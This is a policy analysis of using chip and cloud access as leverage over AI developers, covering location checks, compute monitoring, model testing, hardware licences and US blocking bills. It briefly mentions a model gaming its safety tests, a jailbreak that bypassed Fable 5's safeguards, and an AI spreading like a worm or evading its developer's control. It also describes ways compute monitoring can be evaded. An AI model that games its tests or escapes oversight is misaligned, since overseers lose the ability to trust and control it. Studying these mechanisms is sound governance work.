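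### Does each use weaken the next?

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, sets out the general theory. It argues that global networks tend to develop a few hubs that carry most of the traffic, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the domestic laws and agencies to exercise it, can monitor the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries payment messages between banks. The US used SWIFT's data to track terrorist financing, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

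Nvidia and TSMC are hubs of this kind, and export licensing is the domestic mechanism for exerting pressure through them. But Farrell and Newman also expect states that suffer such pressure, or fear it, to isolate themselves from the network or try to reshape it. If they're right, every use of a chokepoint gives its targets a reason to develop alternatives, and s grows.

China is the obvious test. Jordamøn (2026) argues in *Two Can Play at That Game* that Chinese planners learned from each American reversal that Washington could revoke access, restore it and revoke it again. This argument has considerable merit. In May 2024 China launched its third national semiconductor fund, worth $47.5 billion. Shanghai and other cities then began requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from domestic suppliers.

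However, China wanted its own chip industry before the US imposed controls. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, five years before the US blacklisted Huawei and eight before the first broad controls on AI chips. The controls probably helped by giving Chinese chipmakers customers they had struggled to win, since Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all placed bulk orders with Huawei. But China's own limits on Nvidia imports had the same effect, so nobody can say how much of the acceleration the US controls caused. There is better evidence that restoring access did not undo the effort to replace US chips, since that effort continued after the US decided to allow H200 sales. A suspension may therefore permanently reduce the leverage even if it lasts only a few months.

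A country that wants alternative suppliers of compute may not have them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes that observers often mistake China's ambitions for achievements, and its resources for useful capabilities. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest site. It also calculates that Huawei's output could fall from just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

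That projected fall shows that the theory, when applied to chips, leaves out limits on a country's ability to substitute. The US restricts the machines for making advanced chips as well as the chips themselves, and Somala and Bye doubt that China will have its own versions of the most important machines before 2030. The controls therefore strengthen China's motive to substitute but also slow its progress. For now, the slowing effect looks larger in hardware but smaller in models, where Chinese developers have stayed a few months behind American ones even though China has less than a twentieth of America's compute. They did so partly with smuggled and rented chips, though, and how much they depended on those chips should become clearer over the next year.

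### Calls for sovereign AI

Britain has so far responded to the Fable suspension more with statements than with new compute. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that Baroness Kidron asked the government in the House of Lords whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security had become a national weakness. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that Britain would build strength in parts of the industry that "no one else can do without". As in China, the concern predated the suspension. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, had warned about American cloud companies in January, and MPs took up the subject in April.

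Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund recommended "managed interdependence", which means having more suppliers and closer ties with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. She expected European governments to begin with policies to support their own technology companies. That is a realistic goal, but it does not change where the shared inputs are. According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10 per cent to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries combined. Nscale, a cloud company based in London, is a British success, but it fills its data centres with Nvidia chips and has contracted a large amount of capacity to Anthropic.

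CSIS compares unease about American chips to the second thoughts that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland had about buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly for fear of American control through its software. Countries that reject the F-35 can buy French or Swedish aircraft, but a European developer that rejects Nvidia would find no comparable European chip, and most of the other good chips also come from American designers and TSMC. For several years, then, Britain and its neighbours can probably protect themselves better by storing open weights and preparing systems to run them than by trying to build an independent chip supply.

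### When the threat is strongest

The speed of the cut matters because s grows with time. Suppose that a developer can replace another 5 per cent of its lost compute each month after it starts looking. If the supplier gives no warning, the developer replaces an average of 10 per cent over the first three months after the cut. With the other starting values unchanged, the pressure is 0.6 × 0.9 × $100 million = $54 million a month. If the developer has a year's warning and starts looking immediately, it replaces an average of 70 per cent over those three months. The pressure falls to $18 million a month, and the developer refuses a $20 million condition.

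A condition that costs the developer less to meet can still succeed. If compliance costs $10 million, the developer complies even after a year to prepare for the withdrawal. A supplier whose customers have alternatives should therefore ask for something like a test report and leave demands that would change the developer's business to those with more power.

A sudden cut gives the developer no chance to comply first, but a supplier of a scarce input can give some warning and still keep most of its leverage. A cloud provider or a chip licensing agency would lose little by giving thirty days' notice, because a developer can't replace compute that takes a year or more to buy in that time. A well-prepared software company, however, could replace a withdrawn model almost completely within thirty days.

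## How can compliance with the conditions be checked?

The ways to check compliance, and their weaknesses, depend on whether the condition concerns the location of chips, the use of compute, the behaviour of a model or the conduct of an organisation. A cloud provider that requires an outside test before each release can easily see whether the test report has arrived. A government will find it much harder to learn whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still there, or whether a company in Shenzhen is using rented chips for military work.

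### Where chips are

A registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owner and location from manufacture to disposal. Few factories can make such chips, so a registry could start from fairly complete production records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registries as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

Researchers have assembled a partial substitute from public information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites. Some of the 4.5 million chips it has not traced to a company have entirely unknown owners.

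Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary buildings. A condition that applies only to very large clusters is therefore easier to check than one that covers a few hundred chips.

Inspectors can also visit sites and count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that they also install cameras to detect any removal of chips between visits. Inspections require no new technology, but inspectors need permission to enter, and checking a company with hundreds of sites takes many inspectors. Nvidia already visits some customers after delivery to confirm that its products are where they should be.

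A chip can help prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the signal had at most two milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Timing replies to several servers narrows down the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

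A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Someone could still fake the chip's location by extracting its secret key and answering from another place, so Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, which is already in use, is software of this general kind. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it combines server data with communication delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised location. Installing it was optional at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. They could then show BIS where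 their chips are. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, about half a per cent of the number in Epoch AI's count.

Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen, on the mainland, so a check could not have confirmed that Tencent and ByteDance kept their first H200s in Hong Kong.

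A working location check might have caught the diversion of Nvidia chips from Malaysia to China. Bloomberg reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and the manufacturer Gigabyte then confirmed that the servers had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. With such a check, the chips would either have reported from the wrong country or stopped reporting. A loss of contact would have been a good reason to send an inspector, though not proof of smuggling, since machines also break down.

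Some sellers will accept monitoring if it gets them chips. The November rule on remote access requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers in Malaysia, complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he said his company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if it helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

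### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is one of three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. The last lawmaker whose approval it needed signed off on 3 December 2026, according to Eastland. Congress still has to pass the defence bill.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the mechanism. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections,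 company statements and location signals from the chips. A company's statement provides much less assurance than a signed reply from a chip, so the Act could be demanding or quite weak depending on which mechanism the department chooses.

The committee passed the bill 42 to 0, perhaps because it had made the bill fairly easy for industry to accept. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the bill doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and the commerce secretary can waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* notes that chipmakers would have to report credible information about diverted chips.

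Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits. Inspectors need to come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do, because a site that knows the date can hide the evidence. The objection is sound, but the bill would allow surprise visits, and the department could insist on them.

The chip industry has questioned whether tracking is possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking was feasible for the company. They put nothing in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass. Still, Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe.

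Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese developer can rent chips that stay in their approved building in Malaysia.

### What compute is used for

A cloud provider knows which chips a customer has rented and for how long, because it bills for them. From this it can work out the most computing that the customer could have done. Suppose that a developer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and the developer keeps the chips 40 per cent busy. The total is

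10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁵ operations

This is also the amount of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Heim and colleagues consider billing records difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. But the total is only an upper limit on the compute used for any one job, because the developer may have trained one large model or fifty small ones, or used the whole month's compute to answer customers' questions.

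Power and network data help distinguish training a model from running one for the public, and many providers already collect these data to keep their machines running well. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load. These chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns but exchange little with outside networks, whereas a model in public use has to receive questions and send answers.

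Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one set of experiments, it identified AI jobs with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Heim and colleagues warn that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so the software might do worse in a commercial data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work. Climate simulations and financial models can also keep large numbers of chips busy and so could cause false alarms, but nobody has published a false-alarm rate for methods based on power use.

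A developer can also divide its work among several providers, each of which sees only a part. Banks have a similar problem with criminals who break up a large payment to stay below the reporting limit. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record how fast a customer can compute as well as how much computing it does. A developer that trains for a few weeks at each of several providers would still need an unusually large cluster at each one. Recording speed works less well if the developer uses many small clusters at once. In that case, only somebody who receives every provider's records could add up the parts.

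These records show little about what the work is for. Providers normally can't read a customer's code or data, so they can't tell whether the customer is training a model on biological data or has run a required safety test.

Confidential computing might let a customer prove such facts without revealing the data. A sealed area of the chip runs a program that both sides have approved and signs a statement of the result, for example that a particular model passed a particular test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes existing versions for AI chips as limited to one chip at a time, which is far too few to check a large training run.

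An inspector could also repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. The inspector picks some intervals, redoes the computation and checks that it leads to the next saved copy. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, an inspector who rechecked 20 at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. Both sides would need to trust the computer the inspector uses, and Scher and Thiergart think rival governments would find that very hard to arrange.

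They see more promise in limiting communication between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links among themselves but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry answers to customers, which are short, but not the far larger amount of data that chips must exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. A supplier might use this limit to impose a partial suspension, letting a developer keep serving its existing customers but not train its next large model until it meets the condition.

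### How a model behaves

If the condition requires a developer to fix a flaw, a tester can try the same attack on the model before and after the fix. US officials tested both versions of Fable 5's safeguards in June, for example. A high blocking rate is good evidence that the fix works against the known attack, but not much evidence about other attacks, which may exploit different weaknesses.

A broader test provides more assurance. If a tester makes 300 attempts, chosen at random from a large collection, and all of them fail, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts from that collection would succeed. (If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.) But this result may overstate the protection against attackers, who don't choose at random from the tester's collection and need only one technique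 that works. Fable's testers found no universal jailbreak before its launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a narrower way to bypass its safeguards.

A government that sets a condition of this kind should therefore say in advance which classes of attack the model has to withstand. It should also keep some of the specific tests secret so that the developer can't tune the model to pass them. Testers should include harmless requests too, since a developer could pass any test made up only of dangerous ones by blocking nearly everything.

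The tester also has to confirm that it is testing the model the developer sells, because a developer under pressure might submit a more cautious version. Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing to confirm that the tested weights match those in service, although they doubt that today's chips are secure enough to stop a well-resourced government from cheating. If the model is on public sale, a simpler but partial check is to buy an ordinary subscription and repeat the test after release.

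Some important qualities of models are still hard to test for. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is in its early stages, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, raise the possibility that a model might game its safety tests. A supplier can fairly make access depend on whether a developer ran an agreed test and what the result was, but it has much weaker grounds for treating a pass as proof that the model is safe.

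### What an organisation does

Some conditions cover conduct that leaves few technical traces, such as how carefully a company screens its customers. Auditors can read the company's records and question its staff, but an ordinary audit relies heavily on what the company chooses to show. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed four-level scale for AI audits. The top level includes short-notice visits, tests that destroy samples of the hardware, and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed the scale say its highest levels are not yet feasible.

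Governments often settle for a certification, a signed statement that a company meets the condition. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China depends heavily on certifications signed by the exporter, including those about what its Chinese customers will do. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the Commerce Department would find it difficult or impossible to prove that any certification was knowingly false. The table shows what an investigator could examine for some of the main certifications, and what would remain in doubt.

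| What the exporter certifies | Evidence an investigator could seek | What would remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to China will not delay any American order | Order books and delivery dates | Whether American customers would have got chips sooner without the Chinese sales |
| The buyer has "robust" procedures for screening its customers | Written procedures and customer lists | Whether an ordinary-looking customer is acting for the military |
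| Nobody will use the chips for military or intelligence purposes | Contracts, usage records and site visits | What a job inside the buyer's data centre is really for |
| The buyer has a plan to protect the chips physically | The plan itself and an inspection | Whether the buyer follows the plan between visits |

The promise about American orders would be hard to disprove even with full access to Nvidia's books, because Commerce would have to show what Nvidia and its suppliers would have done if they had not made more chips for China. High-bandwidth memory, which these chips need, is in short supply worldwide, and McGuire doubts that an exporter can credibly promise that making more chips for China will affect no one else.

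The promises about military use are hard to check mainly because the evidence about the buyers' customers is inside Chinese companies that American officials can't inspect without Beijing's agreement. The buyers' documented ties to the military are a reason for suspicion, but they don't prove that a particular customer used particular chips for the military.

Compliance is also hard to judge when it depends on what the exporter believed. If a Chinese customer lies to Nvidia, Nvidia's certification is false, but Nvidia may have believed it. BIS could avoid this problem by asking for more facts and fewer assurances. The rule already requires exporters to list remote users from certain countries, and failing to provide the list is a clear breach whatever the exporter believed. The laboratory test of the chips' performance is also comparatively easy to check, as is the cap on their number, which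 can be checked from shipping records.

Certifications are still useful because they require an exporter to ask questions it might prefer to avoid, and they give its employees something definite to report if the answers are false. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claim, including claims about how a company develops its models.

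In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, to reward people who report illegal chip exports. They could receive 10 to 30 per cent of any fine their information led to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not dismiss or harass employees for making one. An engineer in Shanghai might know far more about the H200s than anybody at Nvidia, but these protections would be of little use to them.

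### How many suspensions would be mistaken?

Any of these methods can miss a breach or wrongly flag a compliant developer. Suppose 10 of 100 sites are in breach, and a test catches 90 per cent of the breaches but also flags 5 per cent of the compliant sites. On average, it will flag 9 sites correctly and 4.5 wrongly. If the supplier suspends every flagged site, a third of its suspensions (4.5 out of 13.5) will fall on compliant sites.

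The share of suspensions that are mistaken rises as more sites comply. If only 2 of the 100 sites are in breach, the same test produces on average 1.8 true alarms and 4.9 false ones, so almost three-quarters of the suspensions are mistaken. A threat that reduces breaches therefore also makes each new alarm less likely to be correct.

Even so, the test in the example would put strong pressure on each developer. In the earlier inequality, the chance of losing access would be 0.9 after refusing (p) and 0.05 after complying (q). With the first example's $70 million a month at stake, the pressure is 0.85 × $70 million, or about $60 million a month. A supplier that looked only at the incentive to comply might accept this test despite objections from wrongly suspended sites.

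A second check before any suspension greatly reduces the unfairness. Suppose an inspector visits each of the 13.5 sites and makes errors at the same rates as the first test but independently of it. The inspector confirms 8.1 of the 9 real breaches and wrongly confirms about 0.2 of the 4.5 false alarms, so fewer than 3 per cent of suspensions are mistaken. The pressure falls only slightly, to about $57 million a month. But the two checks need to rely on different evidence. If both used power data, a climate laboratory that resembled a training run in the first check would probably resemble one in the second.

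Heim and colleagues think that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high, given the possible consequences for a customer reported to a regulator. They recommend that providers ask customers with very large clusters to declare what they are doing, compare the declarations with the technical data, and investigate further when the software's result is uncertain. In the meantime, a provider could limit the suspicious job without restricting the rest of the customer's account. Investigating takes longer than an automatic cut-off, so this approach suits a missing safety test better than a cyberattack in progress.

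### Chips that enforce the condition themselves

The renewable chip licences described earlier combine the check with the penalty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with thousands of small locks spread across the chip, each controlling circuitry the chip needs to work. With 10,000 locks, the design would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Under another proposal, from the research organisation RAND, a chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expires. The basic idea has a commercial precedent, as Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock later.

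If licences last a month, a suspension might take a month to have any effect. Daily licences would make suspensions act quickly, but a fault in the licensing system could then stop the work of every compliant developer.

A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would put a second processor with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case to monitor the instructions and data going in and out. If someone broke into the case, the device would erase its secret keys or permanently disable itself. The processor could sign statements about what the chip has done, such as how much computing a training run used. It could also enforce rules by refusing to run a large training job without permission or shutting down outside a permitted region.

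If the processor only signs statements, the user can still break the rules or withhold the statements, so enforcement requires an outside penalty. Aarne and Petrie give the example of blocking further chip sales. This would be an ordinary conditional withdrawal, but with better evidence of whether the user complied.

Direct enforcement could disable a chip that was stolen or moved to the wrong country, which a signed statement can't do. But it adds less when only some chips have the processor. Aarne and Petrie call such targeted enforcement "an imperfect solution", because people who want to break the rules may obtain chips without the processor. They also doubt that any chip could recognise malicious use in general. The same computation finds a software flaw whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it.

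For a treaty between rival states, Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than automatic enforcement. Under a treaty based on verification, a side that discovers the other cheating can immediately drop its own restrictions. But if the chips themselves enforce the rules and one side has secretly learned to get around them, the other side remains bound by its own chips while the cheater builds up a lead.

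### What is ready to use

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale of readiness. The table gives its ratings for the main ones.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing and technical records, on-site inspections, rough monitoring of power use, suspension of cloud accounts |
| Near-term | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by software |
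| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, FlexHEGs, off-switches built into the chip |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties, limits built into chips on how fast they can communicate |

One estimate is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that the new chips would then take another four years to become widespread enough. Even if the companies began now, a government could not rely on the technology before about 2032.

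Koopmanschap and Barten instead ask whether a method still works when a violation needs fewer chips. They are fairly optimistic about sites that inspectors can enter. Cameras, power measurements and repeated computations can settle many doubts there, and inspectors can have the power cut off if any remain. They are much less confident about finding hidden sites, which become harder to detect as they get smaller.

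The two assessments are compatible because physical access can often make up for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart also argue. A cloud company keeps the chips its customers use in its own buildings. The US government has no such access to data centres in China, so it would gain most from advanced chips there, but China also has the strongest reasons to refuse them.

### Old chips and back doors

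Security features built into new chips don't help with the millions of chips that developers already have. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' sales records, after which owners would return some chips to have a FlexHEG added. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years. Large companies might cooperate if they wanted to keep buying chips, but owners of smuggled chips would be very unlikely to hand them in.

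A government might also hide chips and claim to have lost them. If these chips needed licences to work, the other parties could refuse to renew the licences and wouldn't need to know whether the claim was true. Older chips that don't need licences would keep working, so the other parties would have to accept the uncertainty or search for the missing chips.

Buyers also worry that a security feature might do more than its maker admits. A switch that can disable a chip after a safety breach can also disable it in a trade dispute. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence has no "kill switch", but a foreign government may not trust an American company's assurance. Beijing already suspected that the H200 had hidden vulnerabilities, though no one has shown that it contains any of these enforcement features.

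Aarne and Petrie take this fear seriously, citing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They expect similar weaknesses to be even harder to spot in a chip's physical defences. They suggest that rival countries could design the security processor together and justify each choice to one another. If the countries don't trust each other enough for that, each chip could have a security processor from each side and lock whenever their outputs disagreed. The second processor might raise the cost of the security features from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

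Someone would also have to check that the factories followed the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With only ten altered devices, that chance would fall to 1 per cent, and a single altered device might be enough to steal a model's weights.

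A licence that several governments can issue would reduce the danger of abuse. Under one arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, a developer needs a licence from any one of a group of major states, so its chips stop working only if all of them refuse. No single government could then shut the developer down over tariffs. But one friendly government could also keep licensing the developer after a real breach, so the group would have to include only governments willing to enforce the condition against their own companies.

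## Who should decide on a breach and on the return of access?

Governments willing to enforce a condition can still disagree about whether a developer has broken it. A test report or a power reading is only evidence, so somebody has to decide whether it amounts to a breach, how much access to cut, and later whether the developer has done enough to regain it. The Commerce Department itself made all of these decisions about Fable 5 after learning of Amazon's research.

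A supplier, a government department, a court, an independent regulator or an international body could decide on breaches and on the return of access. The table compares them, using cases from 2025 and 2026 where possible.

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Conflicts of interest | Risk of favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Almost immediate | Knows its own billing and usage records, but little about the customer's models | May compete with the developer, own shares in it or depend on its payments | High: it may indulge large customers and punish rivals |
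| Government department | Hours, as with Fable 5 | Has intelligence reports and its own model testers | May want a trade concession, a fee or the developer's services | High: it can spare companies it likes |
| Court | 17 days to an injunction in California, over six months to a ruling in Washington | Relies on evidence from the two sides | Few | Low, though two courts read similar evidence differently |
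| Independent regulator | Days, if it has emergency powers | Can hire specialists | Staff may want jobs in the industry | Moderate |
| International body | Weeks or months | Can employ inspectors from many countries | Member governments have companies and allies to protect | High if governments vote on each case |

An independent regulator looks like the best compromise, but the main American proposals would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department. Under the July version of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the official in charge. That official could build expertise but would work for a department that also negotiates over chip exports.

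### Enforcing without deciding

One organisation can cut off access on another's instructions. Sastry and colleagues argue that cloud companies should enforce decisions about violations but not make them. They also recommend restricting compute only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs, and attaching substantive and procedural safeguards to every restriction.

Companies in other industries already enforce rules that they don't set. Heim and colleagues point out that airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding for violations that regulations specify. If SpaceX had the same role, it would cut off Anthropic when an outside body found a breach, regardless of Musk's opinion of Claude.

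The arrangement needs an exception for emergencies. Heim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that spreads from computer to computer like a worm. A provider that sees this happening shouldn't wait for a ruling. It could stop the job at once and then have, say, three days to send its evidence to the outside decider, who would either confirm the cutoff or order the provider to restore access. The provider could still act quickly, but it could not use a brief emergency as an excuse to drop a rival permanently.

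The size of the response matters too. Heim and colleagues describe measures ranging from limiting a single workload to closing a customer's account. A provider could also refuse to run an unlicensed model, if it knew which model was running.

Suppose a developer misses the deadline for a safety test report. The provider sends a notice on the first day. After two weeks it refuses to supply extra chips, and after a month it stops large training jobs but lets the developer keep serving customers. It closes the account only after two months. Sanctions researchers warn that slow escalation gives a target time to find substitutes, but two months is short compared with the year or more a developer needs to buy compute on this scale.

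A graded response also makes it easier to decide who should act. A supplier could reasonably refuse a developer extra chips based on its own records, since a mistake would do limited damage. Closing the account could ruin the developer, so an outside body should have to approve that first.

### The blocking powers before Congress

In early December 2026, three broad bills on advanced AI were pending in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models. The bills cover permission to develop, use or release a model, not the supply of chips, but lawmakers face the same questions about proof and restoration.

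Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July version sets out a complete process, from the government's first suspicion to the return of access, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to result from the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

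A preliminary determination would let the secretary issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was imminent. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the risk had passed.

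These terms would have changed the Fable 5 suspension mainly by requiring Lutnick to write down, at the start, his reasons and the conditions for restoring access. That should have lowered q, the chance of staying cut off despite complying. The time limits would have mattered less, because the suspension lasted 18 days, well under 45.

A company that disputed the order could ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. The hearing would need to be very fast, because a provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days.

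### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could not suspend a model itself, even if it found an imminent danger. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports.

| | FRONTIER Act (July version) | Anthropic's leaked draft |
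|---|---|---|
| Power to block | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Standard of proof | Preliminary determination for a provisional order, written finding of imminent catastrophic risk for a final one | The government must persuade the judge of a foreseeable, imminent risk, and gets no deference |
| Review | Hearing and court review after the order | The judge reviews the case before the order |
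| Route back | The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its stated conditions or the risk has passed | The developer would ask the judge to lift the order, as with other injunctions |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises the draft because the government could not block a model that threatened to kill only a few people. However, the July FRONTIER Act has practically the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Anthropic says it took the figures from California law. The draft covers fewer kinds of danger, but the more important difference is who has to be convinced and when.

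Under the draft, the judge is to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't also list the harm from leaving the model running (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). A judge would probably consider this anyway, since the government's whole case would be about it, but a list that includes only the harms of an order could still influence a close decision.

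Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse. Cimino wants courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can over dangerous workplaces. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, on the blog thezvi. Mowshowitz objects that workplace accidents are a poor comparison because a mistake with advanced AI might be irreversible, and wants the government to stop the model first and let the company argue afterwards.

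The two positions are closer than they sound. As Mowshowitz acknowledges, American workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. The order can last at most five days. A similar AI law could have a judge available at night to approve a short suspension within hours and hold a full hearing later that week. The government would lose little time but would have to show its evidence to at least one person outside the administration.

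Anthropic's position may also have changed. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei proposed independent safety testing, with government authority to block models deemed unsafe. That power could be much wider than the one in the leaked draft, depending on who decides which models are unsafe.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government could keep a model off the market by withholding approval, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, likewise calls the administration's supposedly voluntary arrangements a de facto licensing regime, although the executive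 order of 2 June expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

A licensing agency can put heavy pressure on a developer by being slow. The American AI Security Act, a narrower House bill, would set a deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a new model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline. The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by missing it. The agency also has a stake in the outcome, because it uses some of the models it would review.

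The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, combines both approaches. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous and issue emergency orders to halt a model. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months.

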